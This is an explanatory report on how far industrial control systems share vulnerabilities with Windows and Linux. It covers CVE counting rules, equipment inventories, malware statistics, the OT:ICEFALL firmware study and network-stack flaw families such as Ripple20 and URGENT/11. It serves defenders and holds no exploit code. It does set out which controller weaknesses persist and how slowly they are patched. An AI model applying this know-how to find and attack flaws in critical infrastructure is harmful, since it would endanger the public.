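# How much operational technology shares vulnerabilities with commodity operating systems

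## What operational technology is and how it can share a vulnerability

Operational technology (OT) is the computing that monitors or controls physical equipment. It opens valves in waterworks, trips breakers in substations, times assembly lines, and runs the heating and door locks of large buildings. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places OT in all sixteen sectors that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists as critical infrastructure, including banking and hospitals.

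Early OT had little in common with office computing, or information technology (IT). Plants kept it isolated, and it used specialised hardware and protocols that were often proprietary. Later, makers and plant owners replaced much of this with industry-standard computers, operating systems and network equipment, which cost little and let managers see production figures from their desks. Stouffer and colleagues warn that the change left OT far less isolated from the outside world. It also brought office software into plants, along with its security flaws. How much OT has these flaws matters to the people who defend it, and it also matters for AI, because a model that is good at finding flaws in ordinary software can apply that skill to a power station that runs the same software.

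### From the sensor to the office

A water works, for example, may add a chemical to keep the acidity of its water steady. A sensor in the pipe measures the pH and sends the value to a controller, a special-purpose computer in a nearby cabinet. The controller compares the value with the set point, the pH that the operators want, and calculates a correction. It then commands an actuator, here a dosing pump, which adjusts the dose. The sensor measures again, and the loop repeats. Stouffer and colleagues give cycle times for such loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

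The controller here would probably be a programmable logic controller (PLC), which runs a program that engineers wrote for this plant. A pumping station some miles away might have a remote terminal unit instead, which does similar work and reports back by radio or telephone line. Electricity substations have protective relays, which can act on a fault without waiting for the control centre.

Operators supervise the controllers from a control room, where they watch the process and change set points on a screen called a human-machine interface. The control server that supplies the screen polls the controllers for readings at fixed intervals. Engineers program the controllers with software on an engineering workstation, usually a Windows computer. A data server called the historian stores past readings.

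The office network comes last and handles email and billing. Managers want the production figures, so the historian usually has some connection to the office. Stouffer and colleagues recommend a buffer network with firewalls between the two, so that no traffic passes directly across. An air gap, meaning no network connection at all, is stricter.

Their handbook describes OT as increasingly like IT, but also as running operating systems that IT staff may find unconventional. The two descriptions fit different parts of the water works. The control room is full of machines that an office technician would recognise, but the cabinets by the pipes hold equipment that the technician would not.

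### Operating systems, firmware and the records of flaws

An operating system runs a computer's other programs and gives them access to its hardware and network. A commodity operating system is one that offices and data centres also use widely, chiefly Windows and Linux. In the water works, the operator screens, engineering workstation, control server and historian would normally run one. These copies tend to be older than those in offices. Stouffer and colleagues give typical lifetimes of 10 to 15 years for OT components and three to five for IT components, and note that many OT systems run operating system versions that no longer receive patches.

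A real-time operating system is a small operating system that guarantees a response within a set time. Makers use examples such as VxWorks and QNX in controllers and aircraft electronics. A controller may handle far fewer requests than an office server, but it has to act on time, because a late command to a pump can be as bad as a wrong one. The hardware often has limited capacity, so according to Stouffer and colleagues, many of these systems lack encryption, error logging or password protection, and some have no room to add them.

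Firmware is the software built into a device, and normally only the device's maker supplies and updates it. A controller's firmware may contain a real-time operating system, Linux, or a single program with no separate operating system. When a fix for Linux appears, the administrator of an office server can install it the same day, but the owner of a controller that runs the same Linux has to wait for the maker to build and test new firmware. Installing the new firmware then requires a shutdown, which plants often have to schedule days or weeks ahead.

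A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is the public identifier of one disclosed vulnerability. Makers, researchers and plant engineers can use it to be sure they mean the same flaw. Each CVE has a record that describes the flaw and names affected products. Many of the organisations that issue the numbers also make the products.

CVE counts depend partly on the rules for issuing CVEs. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, products that are vulnerable because they contain the same code share one CVE. If the issuer cannot tell whether products contain the same code, it should issue separate numbers, so one flaw can appear as several. A record must name at least one affected product but need not name them all, so the record of a flaw in Linux may mention no controllers even if many contain the flaw. Flaws in software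 that was never publicly available should not get CVEs, which excludes those in a control program that a contractor wrote for a single site.

The number of CVEs was also surging in September, when *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported that CISA had a plan for better records. Outside experts were sceptical, partly because the plan did not address the problem of software identifiers, which a plant would need to match a record to a machine.

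An advisory is a notice from a maker or an agency that describes one or more vulnerabilities and any fix. CISA publishes a separate series for industrial control systems. *Cybersecurity Alerts & Advisories* defines these as concise summaries, mainly of the mitigations that makers of control systems have published for their own products. The entries for 12 June 2025 include ones for a family of Siemens controllers, AVEVA's data-archive software and a group of pan-tilt-zoom cameras. Microsoft is not a maker of control systems in this sense, so a new flaw in Windows would not normally produce an entry, even if every operator screen had it.

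### Directly shared, inherited and OT-specific

The simplest way for a plant to share a flaw with an office is to run the same product. An operator screen that runs Windows has the flaws of that version of Windows. A directly shared flaw like this has the same CVE in both places, and Microsoft's fix applies to both, although the plant may want the maker of its control software to test the fix first.

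An OT product can inherit flaws from components that its maker licensed or copied. A controller's firmware may include the Linux kernel, a free software library, or a licensed network stack, which is the code that handles incoming and outgoing messages. A buyer cannot tell from the label on the cabinet whether the product contains a flaw from one of these components.

Inherited flaws fall into two groups, depending on whether the component also runs outside embedded devices, which are products with a computer built in. Linux is a commodity component that data centres also depend on, as is OpenSSL, a library that encrypts network traffic. A researcher who finds a flaw in OpenSSL while considering only web servers has also found it in every controller that contains the same version. Other components, such as a real-time operating system or a small network stack sold to equipment makers, run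 only in embedded devices. A flaw in such a stack can affect many makers' products without affecting any Windows or Linux computer. Whether to call that flaw shared depends on the purpose. Work on Windows and Linux will not uncover it, but one discovery can still affect a great deal of equipment.

Everything else is an OT-specific weakness, a flaw or missing protection found only in OT products or protocols. Some are ordinary programming mistakes in a maker's own code, and others are design decisions, such as a command that needs no password. Under the CVE rules, issuers should treat an insecure default setting as a vulnerability, but they may decline to if the setting is well documented and widely known. A specification that offers no secure way to use it gets one CVE, but if a secure way exists, each product that ignores it gets its own. The same kind of missing password can therefore be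 counted in the statistics as no flaw, one flaw or dozens.

These categories classify individual flaws, so one machine can have flaws in all of them. An operator's computer might have one flaw in Windows, another in a copy of OpenSSL inside the control software, and a third in code the control system's vendor wrote. The third is OT-specific even though it is on a Windows machine.

The rules also discourage counting inherited flaws twice. Updating a library inside a product does not create a new vulnerability, so the maker's advisory should cite the library's existing CVE. When makers do this, readers can trace an inherited flaw to its origin. However, this is only a recommendation, and it doesn't help when a maker no longer knows which libraries its older products contain.

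### An invented plant with 200 devices

The water works in this example has 200 devices. This figure and those that follow are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Forty devices are Windows or Linux computers. The other 160 are embedded devices, of which 20 run Linux in their firmware, 40 run a licensed embedded operating system or network stack, and 100 run only their manufacturer's own code.

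Of the plant's 200 devices, 40 (20%) share flaws directly. Including the embedded devices that run Linux raises the count to 60 (30%), and including those with any licensed code raises it to 100 (50%). All three percentages are defensible answers to how much of the plant shares its flaws, and they differ only in how broadly "shares" is defined.

Counting flaws instead of machines gives a different result. Suppose each of the 40 computers has 30 known, unpatched flaws and each of the 160 embedded devices has 2. The computers then have 1,200 of the 1,520 flaws, or 79%, although they are a fifth of the machines.

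That 79% depends heavily on how hard people have looked for flaws. Windows and Linux get far more scrutiny than the firmware of a dosing controller, so a controller with 2 known flaws may have only 2, or it may not have been checked. If researchers examined the embedded devices and found 30 flaws in each, the total would rise to 6,000 and the computers' share would fall to 20%, the same as their share of the devices, even though nothing in the plant had changed.

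The 1,520 also counts a flaw once for every machine that has it. Suppose that all 40 computers run the same version of Windows and so have the same 30 flaws, and that the embedded devices come in 40 models, four of each, with no flaw shared between models. The computers then have 30 distinct flaws and the embedded devices have 80, so the computers' share is 30 out of 110, or 27%. A list of CVEs counts flaws this way, with one line per flaw however many machines have it.

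If every remote route to the equipment crosses one of the 40 computers, 100% of those routes depend on a commodity operating system. This includes routes to the 100 devices that run their maker's own code, because an outside intruder would have to get through a Windows or Linux machine to reach them. The intruder would not necessarily need a flaw in Windows, since a stolen password would also work.

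Weighting the count by consequence could give the opposite result. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide to making equipment lists, gives examples for oil and gas that put controllers for critical processes and emergency shutdown systems in the top tier of importance and operator workstations in the bottom one. CISA developed these illustrative examples in working sessions with industry, without inspecting any site. If the water works ranked its equipment the same way, and all its top-tier devices were among the 100 that run their maker's own code, none of its most important equipment would count as shared.

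### Which evidence measures which count

| Count | Result in the invented plant | Evidence that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Devices with a commodity operating system installed | 20% | Equipment inventories |
| Devices, with embedded Linux added | 30% | Inventories plus firmware studies |
| Devices, with any licensed code added | 50% | Firmware studies; for aircraft, certification files |
| Known unpatched flaws, machine by machine | 79% | Inventories with version numbers, matched to CVE lists and patching records |
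| Distinct flaws | 27% | CVE lists and advisories |
| Remote routes that cross a commodity computer | 100% | Network maps; in part, exposure scans and incident reports |

Inventories are the obvious place to start, but they are limited to what owners record. CISA rates the operating system as a high-priority field and the operating system or firmware version as only medium priority. An owner who fills in only the high-priority fields can work out the 20% figure but not the 79%, because "Windows" without a version is not enough to look up which flaws apply. None of the fields CISA recommends records the components inside a device's firmware. The firmware version helps identify them only if the maker has worked out what that version contains and published it.

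In firmware studies, researchers unpack a device's software and identify its components. They can establish that a product contains Linux or a particular network stack, but because they sample products rather than plants, they can't tell how widely each product is used. A model that looks minor in a study may be in half of a region's pumping stations. Finding a flawed library in firmware also does not prove that the device ever runs the flawed part.

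To find known flaws, CISA advises owners to check their inventories against the CVE list and its own catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which covers flaws that attackers have used. The KEV comparison gives a much shorter and arguably more useful list. Advisories cannot replace these checks because they cover distinct flaws in OT makers' products and largely leave out the directly shared ones. Counting advisories will therefore make OT look less like office computing than an inventory of the same plants would.

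Routes are the hardest to measure from outside. Engineers map them by dividing a plant into zones (groups of equipment with the same security needs) and conduits (the channels that carry data between zones). CISA left this step out of its examples for oil and gas, electricity and water because it requires knowledge of the connections at an actual site. Exposure scans, which look for equipment reachable from the internet, find some of the places where a route could begin. Incident reports describe the routes intruders took in known cases.

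Tests of AI models measure whether a model found flaws in particular code or how far it got through a simulated network. They don't measure any of these shares, and their results apply to the water works only to the extent that similar code or a similar route exists there.

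## The operating systems found on plant networks

Plants have Windows computers because control-system makers write most of their supervisory software for Windows. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly malware report from the Russian antivirus company's industrial security team, covers only Windows machines. These include control servers, historians, operator screens, building automation servers, and the desktops and laptops of engineers, operators and people who program controllers. Some are OPC gateways, which pass readings between different makers' products. OPC first stood for "OLE for Process Control", and OLE was Microsoft's technology for linking Windows programs. For years, the standard way for one maker's historian to read another maker's equipment required Windows. A newer version runs on other operating systems, but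 many plants still use the old one.

### Why old versions stay

A control system usually keeps the Windows version it came with for as long as it is in use. Microsoft released Windows 10 in 2015 and stopped supporting most editions in October 2025. If a plant bought a control system with Windows 10 in 2018 and keeps it for 15 years, the upper end of the range that Stouffer and colleagues give, it will be running Windows 10 until 2033, eight years after the ordinary fixes stopped. Microsoft also sells long-term editions for industrial equipment, and some of these still receive fixes, so an inventory that lists only "Windows 10" is not enough to tell whether a machine is out of support.

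*The Legacy OT Dilemma Part 2* (TXOne Networks, 2026) surveyed 550 senior decision-makers in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden and the UK about old Windows systems in their plants. Asked what stops them from replacing these systems, 54% named compatibility with old equipment, 38% cost, 35% the risk of downtime and 21% vendors' lack of support for newer systems. With compatibility, for example, the software that programs a 20-year-old controller may run only on Windows XP, so the plant can't modernise the computer without also replacing the controller, and perhaps the machine it drives. TXOne sells protection for old Windows machines, so it gains when managers decide to keep them, but the reasons are plausible.

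### How much old Windows there is

Most published counts come from companies that sell monitoring or protection to plants. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2023) uses data from network sensors that the company sells to plant owners, and the company's announcement of its *Cyber Signals* report that year gives a separate figure for Windows machines. Claroty (2025), which also sells monitoring, analysed almost a million OT devices, and the trade-press article *Reassessing the OT Threat Landscape* summarises the results. *Identifying Security-Critical Cyber-Physical Components in Industrial Control Systems* (Barrère, Hankin and colleagues, 2019), a paper on security metrics, includes an older count of 850 production networks in its introduction.

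| Source | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, *Digital Defense Report* | OT devices on customers' networks | 25% on unsupported operating systems |
| Microsoft, *Digital Defense Report* | Devices in customers' industrial control networks | 78% with known flaws; 46% with known flaws and no available fix |
| Microsoft, *Cyber Signals* | Windows systems on monitored customer networks | 29% on unsupported versions |
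| Claroty | Almost a million OT devices, mostly in manufacturing, transport and natural resources | 12% with a known exploited flaw |
| TXOne Networks | Managers' estimates for their own organisations | 60% of organisations: old Windows is at least half of their OT |
| Barrère and colleagues, citing an earlier study | Sites, 2017–2018 | 53% with obsolete Windows, such as XP |

The 53% is a share of sites and the 25% is a share of devices, so together they don't show that plants halved their old Windows in five years. A site counts as having obsolete Windows whether it has one XP machine or a hundred. If each of the 850 sites had 200 devices, and each of the 53% had exactly one XP machine, about 450 of 170,000 devices would run XP, or less than 0.3%. The site figure can't be converted into a share of devices, but it is still useful to defenders because an intruder may need only one old machine.

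TXOne's survey suggests much more old Windows than Microsoft's sensors detected. Besides the six in ten organisations in the table, one in six said that more than three-quarters of their operational infrastructure depended on it. Even if every other organisation had none, the average would be about 34%. Microsoft's figure is 25%, and that covers unsupported operating systems of every kind. Part of the gap could be timing, because Windows 10 was still supported in 2023 and machines that were up to date then now count as old. Some of it probably arises because managers asked about an "OT environment" may think of the computers in the control room and forget the controllers in the cabinets. For the share of devices, the sensors are better evidence than the managers' impressions, although Microsoft's figure is now three years old. The public summary of Microsoft's latest *Digital Defense Report*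 (2026) has no newer figure for plants.

The *Digital Defense Report* is also inconsistent about the 46%. In one place Microsoft describes it as 46% of devices with known flaws, which would be 36% of all devices. But its chart adds the 46% to another 32% that customers could patch, to reach the 78% with known flaws. The 46% must therefore be a share of all devices, and about three in five devices with known flaws have no fix available. The chart attributes this to unsupported firmware, so the figure includes controllers as well as computers and doesn't measure how many devices run old versions of Windows.

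Claroty's 12% is far below Microsoft's 78% because it counts only devices with flaws that attackers are known to have used. Claroty found that 7% of devices had a flaw linked to ransomware. The "over 111,000" known exploited vulnerabilities it reported is probably close to a count of affected devices, since no list of exploited flaws is anywhere near that long and 12% of almost a million devices is a little under 120,000. Neither Claroty's percentages nor Microsoft's 78% separates flaws in Windows from flaws in a controller maker's own code, so they don't measure how much of the problem plants share with offices.

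### What the sensors miss

Network sensors find Windows computers more easily than controllers. Barrère and colleagues note that scanning a plant's equipment directly may be too intrusive and raises worries about disruption, so many security products identify devices from recorded network traffic instead. Windows computers constantly announce their names, look for file servers and check for updates, and these messages often reveal the Windows version. A controller may exchange only short readings with one server, in its maker's own protocol, or it may be on a serial cable that carries no network traffic to record.

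If sensors in the invented water works found all 40 Windows or Linux computers but only half of the 160 embedded devices, the inventory would have 120 entries and the commodity share would be 33% instead of 20%. Microsoft's 25% may be too high for the same reason, if readers take it as a share of everything in a plant.

Plant owners' records are not a reliable check on what their networks contain. *The SANS 2025 State of ICS Security Report* (Christopher, 2025) draws on answers from more than 330 professionals and was written for SANS, a security training organisation. According to an infographic on the survey (Dragos, 2025), only 10% of respondents had full visibility at the supervisory level, where the operator screens and control servers are, and detection coverage was worse at the levels below, closer to the equipment. If 90% of respondents lack full visibility in the part of the plant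 that most resembles an office, their lists of controllers are unlikely to be complete.

The samples are also skewed towards organisations that buy security products. A small water utility with no security budget would not appear in Microsoft's data or Claroty's, and it would probably have older machines. Very isolated plants could bias the samples the other way, because they may see no need for monitoring and may also run little Windows. Without a random sample of plants, nobody can say which effect is larger.

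None of these counts gives a share for Linux. Linux runs on some plant servers and network equipment, but much of it is inside products that an inventory may list by maker and model. The direct overlap between OT and commodity operating systems is therefore better documented for Windows than for Linux, and any estimate of it based on inventories alone mostly reflects Windows.

### Virtualisation servers and "IT only" incidents

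Many control-room computers are now virtual. One physical server runs several of them, each with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor divides the hardware between them. Data centres adopted virtualisation to save money on hardware, and plants use it for the control server, the historian and sometimes the operator screens. VMware's ESXi is a widely used hypervisor. It is neither Windows nor Linux, but plants that run it directly share its flaws with its other users.

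This concentrates the risk, which device counts don't show. If the water works moved 30 of its 40 computers onto two physical servers, an inventory might add two entries for the hypervisors, but a flaw in either one would expose about 15 computers, however well the engineers had patched Windows on each. Dragos (2026), which sells OT monitoring and incident response, reports in the post that launched its latest annual review that ransomware groups target ESXi servers that host OT applications. When they encrypt such a server, operators can no longer see or control the process, although the pumps and valves still work.

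An incident like that may never enter the OT statistics. In the press release for the same review, Dragos (2026) says that organisations persistently describe OT incidents as "IT only" because they class engineering workstations and operator screens as IT when these run Windows. Someone who sees an encrypted Windows server records an IT incident, even if the server was the only means of supervising a production line. Dragos earns money from OT incidents, so it has an interest in a broad definition. Still, it makes more sense to define OT by what a machine does than by its operating system, because the consequences of losing the machine depend on its job.

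Counting a plant's Windows computers as IT hides the machines that share flaws with office computers. Only controllers remain in the OT category, so the plant's OT seems to have almost nothing in common with office computing. This labelling can also distort surveys. TXOne Networks' *Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* attributes 96% of OT incidents in 2025 to compromises at the IT level, 56% by direct penetration and 40% as collateral damage. If some respondents counted an engineering workstation as IT, some of those compromises began inside the plant. The 96% figure is good evidence that intruders rarely start with a controller, but weaker evidence that they start in the office.

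### Ordinary malware on industrial computers

Kaspersky's quarterly series measures how often everyday malware reaches plant computers. Kaspersky ICS CERT collects data from Windows machines in the industrial roles listed earlier, where the customer uses Kaspersky's antivirus product and has agreed to share data. It counts a computer as attacked if the product blocked at least one threat on it during the period, then divides the number of attacked computers by the number that sent data.

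The share of industrial control system computers on which malicious objects were blocked is large and has been falling slowly. It was 20.1% in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems in Q3 2025* on Kaspersky's Securelist site. It fell to 19.6% in the first quarter of 2026 and to 19.15% in the second, the lowest since 2022. IntelFusions' *Backdoor surge pushes East Asia up industrial malware ranks* (2026) reports 19.17% for the third quarter. Regional shares range from 7.9% in Northern Europe to 28.0% in Africa.

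Most of the threats Kaspersky blocked are familiar from office networks. In the second quarter, it blocked malicious scripts and phishing pages on 5.42% of the computers, blacklisted websites on 4.31%, worms on 1.43%, viruses on 1.29% and ransomware on 0.16%. Threats from the internet appeared on 7.61% of the computers, so those machines could reach outside services at the time. Most of the worms and viruses on USB sticks and other removable media were either variants of threats from around 2010 or modern cryptocurrency-mining malware.

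Malware of this kind needs a compatible operating system, but not always a vulnerability. A Windows program can run on a fully patched operator screen if someone opens it. In the third quarter, the share in East Asia rose by 5.37 percentage points to 27.2%. Kaspersky attributed much of the rise to XRed, a backdoor program from 2024 that gives an intruder remote control and spreads by infecting files. In the region's electric power industry, Kaspersky blocked threats on 41.82% of the computers, 1.8 times the industry's global average. According to IntelFusions, users apparently set off the surge by opening infected files already stored on their computers. Patching alone would not have prevented this, so a list of shared CVEs understates how much malware exposure plants have in common with offices.

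Malware can also reach factories without coming over the internet. According to Microsoft, during routine maintenance in 2022, malware spread from a contractor's infected laptop to factory systems at a large food and drink company that ran its factories on very old operating systems.

Kaspersky's percentages describe its customers, who are not a representative sample of the world's plants. The United States banned sales of its software in 2024, and the second-quarter report's North American data cover only Canada. The sample also includes biometric systems, such as fingerprint readers at doors, which had the highest share of any sector in the third quarter, at 27.6%. Kaspersky notes that these systems typically have internet access, heavy email use and few security controls, so they are more like office computers than a turbine's control server is. The percentages cover only blocked threats,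 so they don't show how often malware succeeds. They also exclude plant computers with no antivirus product, where malware would be most likely to succeed.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty software update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Linux and macOS computers running CrowdStrike's software were not affected. The outage showed which services fail when many Windows machines stop on the same morning.

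The clearest examples were in transport. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because its crew-tracking system could not catch up. US air traffic control kept operating. In New York, arrival displays went offline while the subway and buses kept running. Some manufacturers were also affected, and Tesla reportedly stopped some production lines. Broadly, the failures hit scheduling and information systems, while much of the equipment that moves trains or separates aircraft kept working.

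This doesn't show that physical operations depend little on Windows, because the crash reached only computers that ran CrowdStrike's software and were connected so that they could receive the update. Microsoft put that at less than 1% of all Windows machines. Plants are less likely than offices to run such software, because it can slow or interfere with control applications. In TXOne's survey, 43% of respondents named the effect on system performance as their top concern about adding security, and the share using this type of protection fell from 51% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. A control room that stayed up that morning may have had many Windows computers without CrowdStrike's software.

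## The software inside controllers

Researchers have to take a controller's firmware apart to learn which operating system it runs and whose code surrounds it. Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023), in *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, did this for 45 product families from ten large vendors. Their findings are usually called OT:ICEFALL. Two of the three work for Forescout, a company that sells network monitoring, and they picked products that were common on the networks of Forescout's customers, which include large corporations and public bodies. For each product, they read the manuals, recorded the messages between the device and its software, and reverse-engineered the code to learn how the device handled those messages. A second researcher checked every finding, and vendors had a chance to dispute it.

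### Operating systems in 45 product families

| Operating system | Share of firmware | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| VxWorks | 22% | Commercial real-time operating system |
| QNX | 14% | Commercial real-time operating system |
| Linux | 13% | Commodity operating system |
| Windows CE | 9% | Microsoft's former system for small devices |
| OS-9 | 4% | Older commercial real-time operating system |
| ITRON | 4% | Family of real-time systems found mainly in Asian products |
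| Custom | 11% | The maker's own |
| Other | 23% | A mixture, often free or obscure |

About an eighth of the firmware runs Linux, the only commodity operating system in the table. Microsoft built Windows CE as a separate system with its own core, so a flaw in desktop Windows doesn't normally exist there. Counting Windows CE as a commodity system would raise the share to 22%. Microsoft ended support for it in 2023.

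The one-eighth figure is rough. If each product family counts once, it represents about six families, and three more would have raised it to 20%. It is also a share of product lines, not installed devices.

Even so, the table suggests that the invented water works has too little licensed code to be realistic. Only 60 of its 160 embedded devices run Linux or a licensed component. In the OT:ICEFALL sample, 66% of the firmware runs one of the six named systems, and only 11% runs something the maker wrote itself. With those proportions, the share of the plant's 200 devices with some licensed or copied code would rise from 50% to between 73% and 91%, depending on what the "other" systems are. The share with a commodity operating system would stay at about 30%.

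The firmware ran on a mix of processors too, with ARM chips in 31%, x86 in 26%, PowerPC in 24% and SuperH in 12%. Wetzels and colleagues conclude that this variety makes reverse engineering more expensive and harder to scale. Skill at finding flaws in Linux on an ordinary server is less useful against OS-9 on a SuperH chip. Some of that skill carries over, because the makers wrote all of the firmware in C, C++ and assembly. Programmers manage memory by hand in these languages, as they do in most of Windows and Linux, and make similar mistakes.

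### Missing passwords and unsigned programs

Most of what the researchers reported had nothing to do with the operating system. They found 53 CVEs in all, and every product had at least one flaw that they call trivial. By their main count, 21 of the CVEs could expose passwords or other credentials. The rest could let an intruder change the device's settings, files or firmware (18), run code on it (10) or get past a login (4). The detailed lists in the paper give slightly different totals.

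Many of the flaws arise because a controller cannot verify who is sending it instructions. A maker can prevent this with a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that the device checks before it accepts a new program. None of the systems that Wetzels and colleagues examined signed their logic, the control program that a plant's engineers write, and 78% of the devices had no cryptographic signing for firmware. Only 51% required any authentication before a firmware update, and some of those used the same fixed password in every unit. A physical switch between normal running and programming can partly compensate, but only 17% of the devices had distinct modes.

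Windows and Linux have no close counterpart to these weaknesses. An office computer normally checks the signature on an operating system update and asks an administrator to log in before making changes, though those checks can have flaws. In controllers, such checks are often missing from a protocol that the maker designed for its own equipment, so studying Windows or Linux would not uncover the problem. Someone who understands the protocol needs little skill to notice the missing check, so an AI model's ability to find subtle errors in large programs matters less here than it would for Windows.

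Patching often cannot fix these flaws, because a patch normally corrects code that does something its author did not intend, and these controllers work as designed. To make a controller require a password with each command, its maker has to change the format of the messages, along with the engineering software, the operator screens and any other controllers that exchange them. A plant would have to upgrade everything together, or leave the old format switched on for the equipment that still needs it. Some controllers have no spare capacity for encryption. New firmware can fix a few of the flaws, such as a built-in password or a missing signature check, but the rest require a new controller or a compensating control, such as a firewall in front of the old one.

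### Certified products and vendors' objections

Wetzels and colleagues found that 74% of the products held at least one security certification. Several of the schemes use IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial security. The researchers think that many certifiers test only whether a feature is present. For example, a tester may record that a product has authentication because its engineering software requires a password, even though the controller accepts commands from anyone. Certifiers may also leave the maker's own engineering protocol, or a network library from another company, out of the test. The 74% doesn't prove that certification makes no difference, because every product in the sample had a flaw, but it does mean that a certificate is poor evidence that a controller requires a password.

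The vendors did not accept all of the findings. The researchers accepted a vendor's view in fewer than five cases. In more than 10 but fewer than 15 cases, the researchers and vendors could not agree, and the researchers published anyway. Two vendors accounted for most of these disagreements. One vendor never replied, so the researchers had to go through CISA.

Some vendors argued that an insecure option kept for compatibility with older equipment is not a vulnerability. Yokogawa declined to assign a CVE for unsigned firmware in its STARDOM controllers, and Emerson disputed five others on similar grounds. Another objection was that announcing a flaw before a fix exists puts customers at greater risk, and one vendor delayed disclosure for months for this reason. Vendors also tend to advise customers to protect the edge of the network, which is reasonable for devices that were never designed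 to handle connections from untrusted users.

The CVE rules give the argument about old equipment some support, because they let an issuer decline to assign a CVE to a well-documented insecure default. Wetzels and colleagues reply that the weakness is in the plant whether or not anyone announces it, and that without a CVE to look up, owners will spend their effort on smaller flaws that have one. Their reply is stronger than the objection, since owners can't put a firewall in front of a weakness they haven't heard of. The missing CVEs also mean that CVE counts understate OT-specific weaknesses.

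### One component, hundreds of products

A maker that wants to connect a pump controller to a network will usually buy or copy a network stack instead of writing one. It adapts the code, builds it into firmware and sells the product, sometimes to another company that rebrands it. When someone finds a flaw in the stack, the supplier fixes its own copy. Each maker then has to hear about the fix, work out which of its products contain the stack, build and test new firmware, and get customers to install it. If any of these steps is missed, the flaw stays in the product.

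Between 2019 and 2021, researchers published five large families of such flaws. The worst in each family could let someone on the network crash a device or run their own code on it. The figures below come from Armis (2019), the device-security company that found URGENT/11; CISA's *Treck TCP/IP Stack (Update I)* and Industrial Cyber's *Cybersecurity vulnerabilities identified in Treck TCP/IP software library* for Ripple20; Tenable's *AMNESIA:33*; CISA's *Multiple RTOS (Update E)* (2021) for BadAlloc; and Siemens' *SSA-044112* (2021) for NUCLEUS:13.

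| Family | Component | Makers | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| URGENT/11 (2019) | IPnet, the network stack in VxWorks | 23 on a partial list, including ABB, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens | VxWorks fix in July 2019; 97% of OT devices with the flaws still unpatched in December 2020 |
| Ripple20 (June 2020) | Treck network stack | 17 with advisories, including ABB, Eaton, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric | Treck's fix in March 2020; CISA added the latest maker in September 2024 |
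| AMNESIA:33 (December 2020) | Four open-source network stacks | 13 with advisories in CISA's first list, including Siemens and Harting | Fixes for maintained versions; none for three abandoned originals |
| BadAlloc (April 2021) | Memory-allocation code in real-time operating systems and libraries | 18 suppliers, including BlackBerry (QNX) and Wind River (VxWorks), and equipment makers such as Hitachi Energy | Most suppliers had updates; the VxWorks fix was still in progress more than seven months later |
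| NUCLEUS:13 (November 2021) | Nucleus NET, a Siemens network stack | Siemens itself, and probably others that license the stack | Updates for several Siemens products; none planned for Nucleus NET, whose users must move to a newer product |

URGENT/11 also affected products that did not run VxWorks. Other operating systems had adopted IPnet before Wind River, which makes VxWorks, bought IPnet's developer, Interpeak, in 2006. Three of the flaws were already in the code by then. By October 2019 Armis had found that six more real-time operating systems supported IPnet. According to Armis, VxWorks runs in more than two billion devices but had only 13 public CVEs in its 32-year history. Armis attributes the low count to closed source code and a lack of interest among researchers.

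The Treck stack circulated under at least seven other names, so a maker could have it without recognising the name "Treck" in a news report. *Ripple20*, by the security company Tenable, notes that makers adapted and configured the stack for their own devices, so researchers need a different way to confirm the flaw in each one. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, joined CISA's list more than four years after the flaws became public.

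Suppliers sometimes make matters worse by fixing a flaw without telling anyone. Forescout's *Concluding Project Memoria*, which sums up 18 months of work on network stacks, describes a flaw in IPnet that another security firm discovered in 2016 but that received no CVE at the time. Forescout's researchers found it again in 2020 and spent months persuading Wind River to assign a number. ABB, Rockwell Automation and Siemens published notices only after that, though their controllers and gas turbines had contained the flaw for years.

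Project Memoria covered 97 flaws in 14 stacks, including those in Ripple20, AMNESIA:33 and NUCLEUS:13. Forescout identified 422 makers that might be using one of the stacks. Of these, 81 had responded publicly: 36 said their products contained the flaws, 41 said theirs did not, and 4 were still checking. Of the 36 with affected products, 23 had published fixes, three were still working on them, and ten did not intend to publish any. Schneider Electric took the longest, releasing its AMNESIA:33 patches 308 days after disclosure.

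Forescout reports that only 5.5% of potentially affected makers (23 of 422) had patched. That figure is too low because it includes makers whose products may never have had the flaw, and about half of those that answered said they were unaffected. Among makers that admitted to the flaw, 64% had a fix, but this is probably too high because makers that answer publicly are also more likely to patch. The true rate must lie between the two, but nobody knows where because most makers have said nothing. Forescout's *Project Memoria* page now gives more than 500 "impacted vendors", but far fewer confirmed the flaw.

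The same stacks run in both plant and office equipment. Forescout found about 250,000 affected devices on its customers' networks, of which 34% were printers, 20% were IP phones and 8% were building automation devices. Of the 14 stacks, only FreeBSD's belongs to an operating system that is common on servers, so a search for flaws in Windows or Linux would have found almost none of the 97 flaws.

The same mistakes also recur in separate code. The BadAlloc flaws are all failures to check the result of a size calculation when a program asks for memory, and 18 suppliers made a version of that mistake. Forescout listed 11 such patterns in network stacks, and found two flaws in the NuttX system that were essentially the same as two in AMNESIA:33. So even when a controller and an office computer share no code, experience with one can help a researcher find flaws in the other.

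According to Siemens' website for Nucleus, more than three billion devices used the software, but SecurityWeek reports that Forescout thinks most of these are components such as the radio chips in phones. The researchers found only thousands of potentially vulnerable devices on the internet.

### Shared controller runtimes

A runtime is the software that runs the engineers' control program inside a controller. It repeatedly reads the inputs, carries out the program and sets the outputs. Many controller makers license one. CODESYS, from a German company, is probably the best known, but OT:ICEFALL has more detail about a competitor, ProConOS, from the German manufacturer Phoenix Contact. Wetzels and colleagues list 13 makers with products at risk from flaws in ProConOS or its protocols, including ABB, Emerson, KUKA, Yaskawa and Yokogawa.

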